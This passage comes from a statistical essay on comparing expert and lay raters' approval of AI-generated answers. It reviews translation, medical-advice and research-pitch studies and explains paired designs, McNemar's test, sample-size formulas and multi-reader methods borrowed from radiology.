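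Marking errors comes close to a check on correctness, since a rater has to highlight a mistranslated phrase and can't just record a dislike. The check is not fully independent of the experts, because the people marking errors belonged to the same profession. It is also unclear from the study why the crowd workers were lenient. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, or read quickly and given most segments a 5.

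WMT's official ranking of Chinese-to-English systems correlated negatively with the ranking by error counts. This is weaker evidence about expertise than it seems, because WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference translation and never used the Chinese source. Freitag and colleagues' comparison on a common scale avoids this problem. All these systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are of little use for judging current machine translation. They do show that as translations improved, a tier of raters adequate for ranking poor systems could become inadequate for ranking good ones.

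### Medical answers

In medicine, a non-expert who approves a wrong answer may act on it. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how often lay people approve such answers. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes" scoring 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "no" 1. Answers with a total of 10 or more points (56%) counted as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy.

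In the main experiment, 96 lay participants each read ten questions, each paired with an answer. The answers were drawn at random from 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, with no source shown. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of advice when asked to imagine themselves as the patient.

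If the physicians' labels are right, these lay raters have a true approval rate of 0.95 and a false approval rate of 0.87, so their Youden's J is 0.08. If 10 more answers in every 100 were accurate, lay approval would rise by less than one percentage point. Participants also found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' (about 4.5 against 4.0 on a five-point scale), whether or not the physicians had judged the AI answers accurate. As with the fiction, clarity may explain some of the approval.

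But the labels are open to doubt. Three "maybes" and a "yes" add up to 9, so an answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician had called it wrong. The physicians who set the labels also seem to have known that an AI system had written the answers. In a follow-up, three of them also rated the doctors' answers, knowing the source of each, while six other physicians rated both kinds without knowing the source. The physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as much less accurate than the doctors', but the ratings from those who didn't know showed no significant difference.

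Different people took part in the two conditions, so some of this may reflect differences in how strict the physicians were. A more worrying explanation is that physicians mark AI answers down for being AI answers. In that case, some "low accuracy" answers were acceptable, and the lay participants were right to approve them. The false approval rate among truly wrong answers could then be higher or lower than 87%, and we can't determine which from the published ratings.

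The study also doesn't provide a fair expert false approval rate to compare with the lay one. The four physicians' verdicts defined which answers were inaccurate, so their own approval of those answers is necessarily low. Shekar and colleagues would have needed separate physicians to judge the answers blind, and a standard that didn't depend on their own verdicts. The six blind raters come closest to meeting the first requirement, but the team compared their ratings of AI and doctors, not their approval of accurate and inaccurate answers.

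The other limitations are more ordinary. GPT-3 was already old when the preprint appeared, the participants were playing patients with conditions they didn't have, and each answer stood alone, whereas a real doctor could have asked follow-up questions. These limitations don't undermine the finding that lay people barely distinguished between answers that physicians had rated very differently, but they make it unwise to assume that the 87% applies to a worried patient using a current chatbot.

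### Research pitches

The clearest exception to the pattern is Gong and colleagues' study, in which journal editors graded research pitches only slightly more accurately than junior researchers did. The study measured accuracy against journal standing rather than either panel's own judgments. Because editors collectively decide what journals publish, this measure should have given them an advantage.

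The 4.5-point difference is too uncertain to show that the groups are equal, and the data are compatible with a modest advantage for the editors. The editors gave 384 ratings and the junior researchers gave 2,530. If every rating is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the editors' advantage runs from −1 to 10 points. The true interval is wider because each person gave several ratings.

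The editors' and juniors' majority votes were about equally accurate, but two differences complicate the comparison. Each pitch had on average about three votes from editors and 21 from juniors, and larger panels tend to be more accurate when individual raters do better than chance. Gong and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew junior panels as small as the editors' panels, and the two groups' accuracy was still indistinguishable. The team also excluded ties, which left 89 of the 120 pitches for the editors and 103 for the juniors, so the two accuracy figures cover different sets of pitches.

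The team trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on other pitches labelled by journal standing, and it graded the same 120 pitches with 59.2% accuracy. The pitches contained no methods or results, but their text evidently held clues that both groups of people missed. Those clues may have indicated which topics and phrasing top journals like, rather than which research was good.

The editors also failed to agree with one another, with a κ of only 0.047. They agreed moderately, at 0.307, on a measure that gives credit for near misses, which suggests that they shared some sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between grades in different places. Experts in the other studies did agree with one another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which concerns emotional support from language models, agreement on three aspects of a reply was 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 between two clinically trained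 raters, and 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 among lay raters. The comparison between expert and lay raters is loose because the experts' figures are weighted kappas from a subset of the material and the lay figures are intraclass correlations.

Expertise may have mattered more in translation because translators can check a doubtful phrase against the source, whereas editors rarely learn quickly whether they have judged an idea correctly. However, these studies differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

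### The observed gaps

The studies use different units, so their gaps can't be averaged or ranked by size. Studies marked "Preference" in the last column can show that two tiers differ but not which one is right.

| Study | Non-experts and experts | Measure | Non-experts | Experts | What it can speak to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted text | 516 general readers, 28 MFA-trained writers | Choices of the AI text for quality | About 57% | About 27% | Preference |
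| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned text | The same groups | Choices of the AI text for quality | 70% | 58% | Preference |
| Toral and colleagues | 3 bilingual researchers, 2 professional translators | Human translation's lead over Microsoft's, in TrueSkill points | 0.38 | 1.05 | Preference, though raters could check the source |
| Freitag and colleagues, English to German | 276 crowd workers, 6 professional translators | Score of the best machine translation, out of 6 | 5.11 | 3.95 | Correctness, as far as other professionals' error marking is right |
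| Freitag and colleagues, Chinese to English | 70 crowd workers, 6 professional translators | Score of the best machine translation, out of 6 | 5.04 | 4.03 | Correctness, with the same condition |
| Shekar and colleagues | 96 lay participants; 4 physicians set the labels | Approval of low-accuracy AI answers | 87% | No independent figure | Correctness for the lay tier only, if the labels are right |
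| Gong and colleagues | 174 junior researchers, 48 editors | Accuracy of grades | 31.7% | 36.2% | Correctness, if journal standing reflects quality |

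## Why should every tier judge the same items?

In most of the studies above, experts and non-experts judged the same texts. Researchers could instead randomly assign each tier its own set of texts. This would also give an unbiased estimate of the approval gap, since neither tier gets easier texts on average. But in any one study, one tier's set will happen to be somewhat easier, which will shift the estimate.

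If a system gives correct answers 60% of the time, two separately drawn sets of 100 answers will differ by seven or more correct answers about a third of the time. If the experts' set has seven fewer, the approval rate of the discerning experts from the earlier example will be about four points lower, and the gap between tiers will look four points wider even though the raters are the same. In a *paired design*, every tier judges the same items, so the sets can't differ in this way.

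### What pairing does to the variance

Let L be 1 if the lay tier approves an item and 0 if it doesn't, and let E be the same for the expert tier. The approval gap is the average of L − E over the items. Its precision depends on how much L − E varies from item to item:

Var(L − E) = Var(L) + Var(E) − 2Cov(L, E).

The covariance, Cov(L, E), is positive if the tiers tend to approve the same items. If the tiers judge separate sets of items, no item has a verdict from both, so the covariance term disappears and the variance is Var(L) + Var(E).

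Suppose lay raters approve 75% of items, experts approve 61%, and 53% of items are approved by both. The variance of a yes-or-no verdict is p(1 − p), so Var(L) = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and Var(E) = 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.2379. The covariance is the share that both approve minus the share expected by chance, 0.53 − 0.75 × 0.61 = 0.0725. The variance of the difference is 0.1875 + 0.2379 = 0.4254 if the tiers judge separate sets of items, and sharing items reduces it by twice the covariance, to 0.4254 − 0.145 = 0.2804. Dividing by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap. With 100 items per tier, the standard error is 6.5 points for separate sets and 5.3 for shared items.

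*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired analysis for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two tiers of raters. The paper splits each score into a part that depends on the question and a random remainder. For a tier, the first part would be the share of all its possible raters who would approve the item, and the remainder would depend on who judged it. Only the first part can be correlated between tiers, so pairing removes the variation in difficulty that the tiers share but not the noise in individual verdicts.

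If the two tiers' variances are about equal, pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the tiers. In the example, the correlation is 0.34, so the variance falls by 34%. For a correlation of 0.5, Miller gives the reduction as a third, but his formula gives a half. The same error inflates his estimate of how many questions a benchmark needs to detect a three-point difference, which should be about 727 rather than about 969.

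### Testing the gap on the items that split the tiers

A two-by-two table of the verdicts is enough to test the gap. This one shows the example, where each tier gives one verdict on each of 100 items.

| | Experts approve | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters approve | 53 | 22 | 75 |
| Lay raters reject | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The gap is 75 − 61 = 14 items, which is also 22 − 8. The 53 items that both tiers approve and the 17 that both reject contribute nothing to it. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 30 *discordant* items, on which the tiers differ. If the tiers had the same approval rate, a discordant item would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

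z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

where b is the number of items that only lay raters approve and c the number that only experts approve. Here z = 14/√30 = 2.56, which gives a p-value of 0.011. An analyst who forgot the pairing and compared 75% with 61% as if they came from separate sets would get p = 0.034.

Advice differs on which version of the test to use. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives p = 0.016 here. Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, prefer it to the approximation above. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in up to 5% of studies, but the exact version averaged only about 2%, so it is stricter than necessary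 and misses real gaps.

The simple approximation went over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never above 5.4%. The mid-p version never went over 5% and detected real differences almost as often as the approximation, so it is a good default for a study with few discordant items. The mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split, or 0.0161 − 0.0055 = 0.011 in the example.

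*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that compares language models using the exact version of McNemar's test below 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected version above that. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both versions because they are too strict.

McNemar's test requires each tier's verdict on every item, which published approval rates don't provide. For totals of 75 and 61, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.0002, if the tiers disagree on as few items as possible, to 0.08, if they disagree on as many as possible. Chandrahas had only total scores when he compared nine language models on a public benchmark, so he had to use an unpaired test, which tends to miss differences when the same questions are hard for every model. A study of rater tiers should publish a table with one row per verdict so that others can repeat the paired analysis.

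For three or more tiers, Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test. If k tiers judge every item, then

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(tier's approvals − average approvals per tier)² / Σ u(k − u),

where u is the number of tiers that approve an item, and the second sum runs over all items. Items on which every tier agrees contribute zero to that sum. Suppose a third tier of trained non-specialists approves 68 of the 100 items, and the three tiers disagree on 40 items in total. The numerator is 6 × (7² + 0² + 7²) = 588. Each of the 40 items contributes 2 to the denominator, so Q = 588/80 = 7.35. Compared with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, this gives p = 0.025.

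A significant Q shows that at least one tier differs from the others, but not which one. To find out, researchers can run McNemar's test on each pair of tiers and correct for the three tests. Q also doesn't take the order of the tiers into account. If the study set out to compare lay raters with specialists, researchers can run McNemar's test on those two tiers without running Q first.

### How many shared items does a study need?

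The usual target is an 80% probability of finding a true gap significant at the 5% level. For shared items, Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* gives a formula published by Connor in 1987:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g².

Here g is the gap and d is the share of discordant items. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% probability. In the example, lay raters alone approve 22% of items and experts alone approve 8%, so g = 0.14 and d = 0.30:

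n = [1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √0.2804]² / 0.0196 ≈ 118 shared items.

For separate sets, the manual of the statistics package Stata gives the standard method, which for tiers of equal size comes to

n per tier = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(Var(L) + Var(E))]² / g²,

where p is the average of the two approval rates, here 0.68. The result is

n = [1.96 × √0.4352 + 0.84 × √0.4254]² / 0.0196 ≈ 173 items per tier.

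The paired study therefore needs 118 answers and 236 verdicts, while the unpaired one needs 346 of each. If somebody has to check each answer for correctness, the difference in the number of answers may matter more than the difference in verdicts.

A study's *detectable gap* is the smallest true gap that it has an 80% chance of finding significant. It is 14 points with 118 shared items and about 17 points with two separate sets of 118. An alternative formula by Miettinen gives 114 shared items for the example instead of 118. According to the documentation for the statistics package SAS, Miettinen's formula is slightly more accurate than Connor's but liable to give too few items.

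Pairing saves more when the tiers' verdicts are more closely correlated. In the table, approval stays at 75% and 61%, and only the overlap between verdicts changes.

| Only lay raters approve | Only experts approve | Correlation between tiers | Shared items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 0.72 | 54 |
| 18% | 4% | 0.53 | 86 |
| 22% | 8% | 0.34 | 118 |
| 26% | 12% | 0.15 | 150 |
| 29.25% | 15.25% | 0 | 176 |
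| 39% | 25% | −0.46 | 254 |

At zero correlation, pairing no longer reduces the number of verdicts needed. The figure is 176 instead of 173 because the two tests estimate the variance slightly differently. A paired study would still need only half as many distinct answers. With a negative correlation, pairing makes the estimate less precise. The correlation could be negative if experts disliked features that lay raters liked, such as a confident tone.

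Higher correlation between paired ratings also increases power, the probability of detecting a true difference. With 100 pairs and proportions of 53% and 43%, Stata's *power pairedproportions* gives a power of 35% at a correlation of 0.2 and 87% at 0.8.

The discordant share is hard to guess in advance. In *Sample Sizes for Comparing Dependent Proportions*, Lewis and Sauro analysed 50 published uses of McNemar's test, and their figures imply discordant shares from about 2% to 100%. If the guess is too low, the study will be too small. For example, if researchers planned for 22% discordant items and used 86 items, but the true share was 30%, they would have about a 66% chance of detecting the 14-point gap. A pilot in which both tiers judge a few dozen items gives a rough estimate, and it is wise to plan for somewhat more disagreement than the pilot finds.

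All these calculations treat the raters as fixed, so they describe what would happen if the same people judged new items. The next section adds variation between raters.

### Does the gap differ between two AI systems?

A developer may want to know whether a new release has widened the gap between lay and expert approval. This is a question about the *tier-by-system interaction*, also called a difference of differences:

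D = (lay approval of B − expert approval of B) − (lay approval of A − expert approval of A).

Rearranging the terms shows that D equals the rise in lay approval from A to B minus the rise in expert approval. If D is positive, the new system has gained more approval from lay raters than from experts.

Testing each system's gap separately doesn't show whether the gaps differ. Suppose the gap is 14 points for A and 8 for B, each with a standard error of 5.3. Only A's gap is significant, but the 6-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 7.5, so the data are compatible with equal gaps.

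Estimating D takes more data because it combines four verdicts, each with its own noise. If the two systems' gaps vary from item to item as in the example and are unrelated to each other, the variance of D is 2 × 0.2804 = 0.5608. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to D, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / D².

Detecting a 14-point change in the gap, say from 14 to 28 points, takes about 225 answers from each system. That is about twice as many answers per system as detecting a single 14-point gap, and almost four times as many verdicts (900 rather than 236). Realistic changes are often smaller than the gap itself, and detecting a 7-point change takes about 900 answers from each system and 3,600 verdicts.

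Giving both systems the same questions can reduce these numbers. Researchers can then calculate D for each question and average the results. Some questions probably produce a gap whichever system answers them, because they concern something that lay raters can't judge. If the correlation between the two systems' gaps across questions is 0.3, the variance of D falls by 30%, and 157 questions give the same precision as 225 would if the systems answered different ones.

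Reuse has a drawback, because a rater who judged both answers to a question would bring what she learned from the first to the second. The tiers can avoid this by splitting into two groups:

| Group within each tier | Questions 1–100 | Questions 101–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Answers from system A | Answers from system B |
| Group 2 | Answers from system B | Answers from system A |

Each rater judges both systems but never sees the same question twice. If group 1 is stricter, it lowers A's ratings on the first half of the questions and B's on the second half, so its strictness largely cancels out of the comparison.

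New questions are better if the old ones have become public or the developer has used them to improve the new system, because that system may then do well on those questions in particular. Researchers should draw the new questions from the same source, have both systems answer them, and collect new verdicts on both, because comparing this month's gap with one measured last year would mix a change in the system with any change in the raters. If the gaps on individual questions are unrelated between systems, reusing questions has no benefit, and using different questions for each system covers more of them.

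#### Two traps in reading the interaction

The direction of D can also depend on the scale. Suppose lay approval rises from 75% to 90% and expert approval from 61% to 80%. The gap shrinks from 14 to 10 percentage points, but the lay raters' odds of approving rise from 1.9 to 2.25 times the experts' odds, so the gap grows on the odds scale. Both scales are valid, so researchers should choose one before they see the results. Percentage points are usually easier to relate to a decision.

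A change in the gap also doesn't establish that the new system is better at misleading lay raters, because it may only reflect a change in the share of correct answers. To find out whether wrong answers have become more persuasive to one tier than to the other, researchers need to restrict D to questions that both systems got wrong, as Wen and colleagues also did. This requires a larger set of questions. If both systems are wrong on a quarter of them, researchers need 900 questions to get 225 usable ones.

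### Rules for collecting the verdicts

Comparing tiers on shared items is fair only if every tier judges them under the same conditions. Raters should not know the source of an answer, including which release produced it, or see other tiers' verdicts. Knowing the source may well have affected the physicians' ratings in the study by Shekar and colleagues. If experts know which answers come from an AI system and lay raters don't, the gap in their approval will partly reflect the experts' opinion of AI.

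Hiding the label may not be enough, because many answers have a recognisable style. Researchers can remove phrases that identify the system, as long as every tier sees the edited version. They can also ask raters at the end to guess the source of each answer. If experts guess well and lay raters don't, blinding has worked only for the lay raters.

Each rater should get the items in a separate random order. People tire, and they may become stricter after seeing several bad answers. If every rater saw the same order, these effects would always fall on the same items. If one tier also tired faster than another, its fatigue would look like a difference in expertise on the later items.

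When raters choose between two answers, researchers should also randomise which answer comes first. Düvel and Kopiez explain that single judgements and forced choices are open to different biases. Raters who judge single answers may say yes too readily, which is leniency. Raters who must choose between two answers can't favour both, but they may favour the first. Differences in leniency therefore can't explain a gap between tiers in forced choices. However, a forced choice doesn't show whether the rater would have accepted either answer, and users of an AI system usually see only one.

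Each rater should see a question only once, unless the task is to compare answers. A rater who sees two contradictory answers to the same question can tell that at least one is wrong. This clue probably helps lay raters more than specialists, who are more likely to spot the error without it, so repeating questions could make the gap between the two groups look smaller than it is.

The task wording and response options must also be identical across tiers. If lay raters judge whether an answer is "helpful" and experts judge whether it is "accurate", the gap in approval reflects the difference in questions as well as the difference in expertise. If only experts have a "not sure" button, their approval rate will be lower when analysts count "not sure" responses as rejections.

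If an expert skips an item, the lay verdict on it can't be paired, so the analysts should drop the item for both tiers or ask another expert to judge it. A high number of skipped items is also a concern, because experts may skip the hardest ones.

Researchers should draw the items at random from the answers they want to learn about, before anyone has judged them. Questions about the same patient or document are not independent, and the standard error has to allow for that. Miller found that on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as one that assumed the questions were independent.

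### Why not pick the items on which the tiers disagree?

Keeping only the items on which the tiers disagree exaggerates the gap in approval, though researchers may be tempted to do it to save expert time. In the example of 100 items, that would leave 30, of which lay raters approved 22 and experts 8. The gap on those items is 14/30, or 47 percentage points, compared with 14 on all 100.

New raters would not reproduce this figure, because some of the disagreements happened by chance. In an extreme case, expertise makes no difference, and every rater in both tiers approves every item with a probability of 70%. If one lay rater and one expert judge each of 1,000 items, there will be about 0.7 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 210 items that the lay rater approved and the expert rejected. A researcher could present these as 210 answers that fool lay people. The gap on these items is 100 points because they were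 selected for this disagreement, and it would be about zero if new raters from each tier judged them.

Choosing items by one tier's verdicts also biases the comparison. To save money, a company might send its experts only the answers that lay raters have approved. In the example, experts approve 53 of those 75 answers, or 71%, while lay approval is 100% because of how the company chose the items. The apparent gap is 29 points, twice the true gap.

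The company can correct this by also sending the experts a random sample of the answers that lay raters rejected. Experts would approve 8 of the 25 rejected answers, or 32%, and the sample would estimate that share. Weighting the two groups by size then gives the experts' overall approval rate: 0.75 × 71% + 0.25 × 32% = 61%. The correction requires every answer to have a known, nonzero chance of reaching an expert.

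Choosing items by something other than the study's own verdicts is much safer. Researchers can include extra questions on difficult topics, or extra answers that an independent check has found to be wrong, and then weight the results to match the original mix of items. Without the weights, the gap between tiers applies only to the kind of items they chose. To collect answers that mislead lay raters, they can use the first round of verdicts to find candidates and then have new raters from both tiers judge them.

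## How many raters are needed, and how many items?

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that the same people would judge any new items. This assumption is fine for a company that wants to know how its own three medical reviewers differ from its users. A claim about doctors in general requires sampling more doctors, because another study would hire different ones.

Suppose the approval rates of all the doctors a company might hire have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of four doctors then has a standard deviation of 15/√4 = 7.5 points because of who happened to be hired. If the four read 1,000 answers instead of 100, the company will know those four doctors' average more precisely, but the 7.5-point standard deviation from hiring will not shrink.

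Psychologists have often made the reverse mistake of treating their participants as a sample while ignoring that the words or faces they showed were a sample too. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that ignoring either sample can produce far too many false positives, and they suspect that many failed replications stem from this.

### Raters and items as two samples

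Statisticians call a factor *random* if the study includes only a sample of its possible values, and *fixed* if the study includes all the values of interest. In an approval study, raters and items are random and expertise tier is fixed. Raters are *nested* in tiers, because nobody is both a layperson and a specialist in the same subject. Items are *crossed* with tiers, because every tier judges every item. If each rater also judges every item, raters and items are crossed with each other, and a model that includes both has *crossed random effects*.

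For such a fully crossed study, the variance of the measured gap is

R_lay/n_lay + R_exp/n_exp + G/m + S_lay/(n_lay × m) + S_exp/(n_exp × m),

where n is the number of raters in a tier and m is the number of items.

- R is the *rater variance*, which measures how much a tier's raters differ in their overall approval rates.
- G is the *item-gap variance*. It measures how much the gap would vary from item to item if everybody in both populations judged every item.
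- S is the *residual variance* of a single verdict. It comes from a rater's particular reaction to an item and from plain inconsistency.

The general difficulty of the items doesn't appear, because pairing removes it.

With tiers of equal size, this is the formula that Judd and colleagues give for raters nested in conditions and items crossed with conditions. But they code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so the software reports the variance of the tier effect across items as a quarter of G. An analyst who estimates G from a pilot study that uses this coding has to multiply the reported variance by four.

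### An example with four or twelve experts

This example uses 100 items and 40 lay raters who each judge every item, with R = 0.0043 and S = 0.15 in both tiers and G = 0.1225. The R value is an estimate for the physicians in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, which a later section describes. Using it for lay raters is an assumption, as are the other inputs. A G of 0.1225 means the gap has a standard deviation of 35 points across items. An S of 0.15 is roughly what would result if 82% of a tier's raters agreed on each item. These inputs suit answers that about half the raters approve, so they do not continue the earlier example with approval rates of 75% and 61%.

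If four experts judge everything, the variance of the gap is

0.0043/40 + 0.0043/4 + 0.1225/100 + 0.15/4,000 + 0.15/400 ≈ 0.0028.

The standard error is the square root of this, 5.3 points. The detectable gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error, or about 15 points.

If twelve experts share the same 400 judgements, in three groups of four that each read a third of the items, every item still gets four expert verdicts. Only the expert rater term changes, from 0.0043/4 to 0.0043/12, and the detectable gap falls to about 13 points.

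A rater variance of 0.0043 corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 points between raters, which is fairly small. The table also shows results for a variance of 0.0225, a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Experts | Items in the study | Items per expert | Expert judgements | Detectable gap, R = 0.0043 | Detectable gap, R = 0.0225 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 15 points | 25 points |
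| 12 | 100 | About 33 | 400 | 13 points | 18 points |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | 12 points | 17 points |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 | 11 points | 23 points |

When experts are much alike, items are the larger source of uncertainty, so adding more of them helps most. If experts differ a lot, hiring eight more helps far more than quadrupling the number of items. Tripling the twelve experts' workload adds only about a point in either column.

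An analyst who ignored the rater terms would get a standard error of 4.0 points and a detectable gap of 11 points, no matter how much the experts differed from one another. Using that standard error, a study with four experts would find a "significant" gap between two populations with the same approval rate about 14% of the time with the smaller rater variance and 37% with the larger one, instead of 5%.

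#### Why 1.96 is too small with four experts

The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 apply when the analyst knows the standard error. In practice she has to estimate it, and she has data from only four experts to estimate how much experts differ. When a standard deviation is estimated from four normally distributed values, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

The usual remedy is to replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which has wider tails when there are few degrees of freedom. Four experts give three degrees of freedom, and the items give 99. Satterthwaite's approximation, which Judd and colleagues use for their power calculations, combines these according to how much each source contributes to the total variance. In the example, it gives about 11 degrees of freedom with the smaller rater variance and 5 with the larger, so the threshold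 for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.20 and 2.57 respectively. The detectable gap with four experts then grows from 15 to about 16 points with the smaller variance, and from 25 to about 31 with the larger. With twelve experts, the correction adds less than a point.

### More items can't replace missing experts

As the number of items grows, every term of the formula that contains m shrinks towards zero, but R_exp/n_exp stays the same. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) explain in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, following Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), that if one of the two samples is small, the required size of the other rises steeply and can become infinite. Increasing only the other sample therefore raises power up to a ceiling, which may be well below 80%.

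With four experts and a rater variance of 0.0225, the standard error can't fall below 7.5 points, even with unlimited items and unlimited lay raters. The detectable gap can't fall below 21 points, and a true gap of 14 points would reach significance in at most 46% of studies. Both figures use the normal multipliers, so they overstate the study's ability to detect a gap.

Having few items also limits statistical power, no matter how many raters respond. Judd and colleagues plot power for experiments with only 8 or 32 stimuli and up to 4,096 participants, and the curves level off as the number of participants grows. Similarly, a company that asks 4,000 users about the same ten answers will learn very little about its system's other answers.

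### How radiologists handle the problem

Radiology has dealt with the same problem for decades, because comparing two kinds of scan requires radiologists, whose readings differ. The standard solution is the *multi-reller multi-case* study, in which several readers interpret the same patients' images and the analysis treats both readers and cases as samples. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this design for testing new technology.

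*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) shows how much the choice of samples matters. Hillis and Schartz start from a study in which five radiologists read two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients, looking for a tear in the aorta. The outcome was the AUC, the probability that a reader rates a random diseased case as more suspicious than a random healthy one. They calculate how many cases a new five-reader study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 difference in AUC.

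| What the conclusion applies to | Cases needed with five readers |
|---|---|
| Similar readers and similar cases | 213 |
| Similar readers, but only these cases | 166 |
| Similar cases, but only these readers | 126 |

A study with six readers would need only 170 cases to support the broadest conclusion. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough because of the power ceiling.

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and limiting the conclusion to those people. Four is a lenient minimum for comparing expertise tiers. In their MRI example, each radiologist read both kinds of scan, so her general severity largely cancelled out. An expert can't also judge as a layperson, so in an approval study each expert's severity affects the measured difference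 between tiers.

Using separate readers for each kind of scan requires more readings. In the MRI example, a study in which eight readers each interpret both kinds of scan for 134 patients has about 80% power and requires 2,144 readings. With separate readers, the same power requires ten readers per scan type and 135 patients, or 2,700 readings.

#### The Obuchowski-Rockette analysis

The most common method for these studies is the Obuchowski-Rockette method. The analyst reduces each reader's verdicts to one figure, such as the AUC or the share of diseased patients that the reader flags, then runs an analysis of variance on these figures. In an ordinary analysis of variance the errors are independent, but here they are correlated because the readers saw the same cases and all do worse if those cases happen to be hard.

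For readers nested in tiers, the model is

reader's figure = overall mean + tier effect + reader effect + error.

The errors of two readers in the same tier have a covariance, Cov2, and those of two readers in different tiers have another, Cov3. Analysts can estimate both by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating every reader's figure, a procedure known as the jackknife. With n readers in each tier, reader variance R and error variance V, the variance of the gap is

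2 × [(R + V − Cov2)/n + Cov2 − Cov3].

For plain approval rates, the Obuchowski-Rockette formula is the same as the one at the start of this section, in different notation: V − Cov2 equals S/m, and 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3) equals G/m. It also works for figures that aren't simple averages over all items, such as Youden's J. An analyst can therefore calculate J for each rater and compare the tiers on discrimination, with a standard error that accounts for the sampling of both raters and items.

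Hillis's *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data* shows how to derive such formulas for any balanced design. But tiers are rarely balanced, because lay raters are much easier to recruit. *Obuchowski-Rockette analysis for multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) readers-nested-in-test study designs* (Soh and Hillis, 2023) extends the method to groups of different sizes. In its example, 53 Australian and 15 Singaporean breast radiologists interpreted the same test in their own countries.

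The smaller group limits the precision. If both groups have the same rater variance, R, the rater terms for 53 and 15 readers add up to R × (1/53 + 1/15) = 0.086R. Two equal groups of about 23 would give about the same total with 46 readers instead of 68.

Small groups of raters remain common. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* (2026) used a nested analysis to compare two groups of four readers. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping* (2026) had 1,428 readings of heart scans but only six readers, two at each of three levels of experience. Six readers may be enough for its main question, whether a coloured overlay helps, because every reader worked with and without the overlay. However, two readers per level would be a weak basis for saying how experts differ from junior residents.

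Hillis and Schartz note that comparisons between residents and radiologists are often secondary analyses that treat cases as fixed to gain power. The conclusion then applies only to the cases in the study. This is a serious limitation for an approval study, because readers usually want to know how two tiers would compare on the system's future answers, not just on a particular set of 100.

### Sharing the items out between blocks

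Specialists may refuse to read hundreds of answers each. In a *split-plot* design, researchers randomly divide the raters and items into blocks, and each rater judges all the items in their own block and no others. The twelve experts in the earlier example worked this way.

*Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) applies the split-plot design to a trial of computer-aided detection of breast cancer. The trial's 36 readers and 200 patients formed four blocks of nine readers and 50 patients each, so each reader interpreted the mammograms of 50 patients instead of 200, both with and without the computer's help.

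Three methods of analysing the trial (a modified Obuchowski-Rockette test, an analysis of variance on averages, and a method based on U-statistics) all gave an estimated AUC improvement of 0.0076, with p-values between 0.064 and 0.079. In simulations, all three had false-positive rates close to or slightly below the intended 5%. The choice of method therefore matters little with this many readers.

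*Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* also compares the efficiency of several layouts relative to the two-block design, which is set to 1. Each patient has two kinds of image.

| Layout | Readers | Patients | Readings per reader | Total readings | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything | 6 | 60 | 120 | 720 | 0.83 |
| Everyone reads everything | 6 | 120 | 240 | 1,440 | 1.16 |
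| Two blocks | 6 | 120 | 120 | 720 | 1.00 |
| Three blocks | 9 | 120 | 80 | 720 | 1.20 |
| Four blocks | 12 | 120 | 60 | 720 | 1.33 |
| Separate readers for each kind of image | 12 | 120 | 120 | 1,440 | 0.90 |

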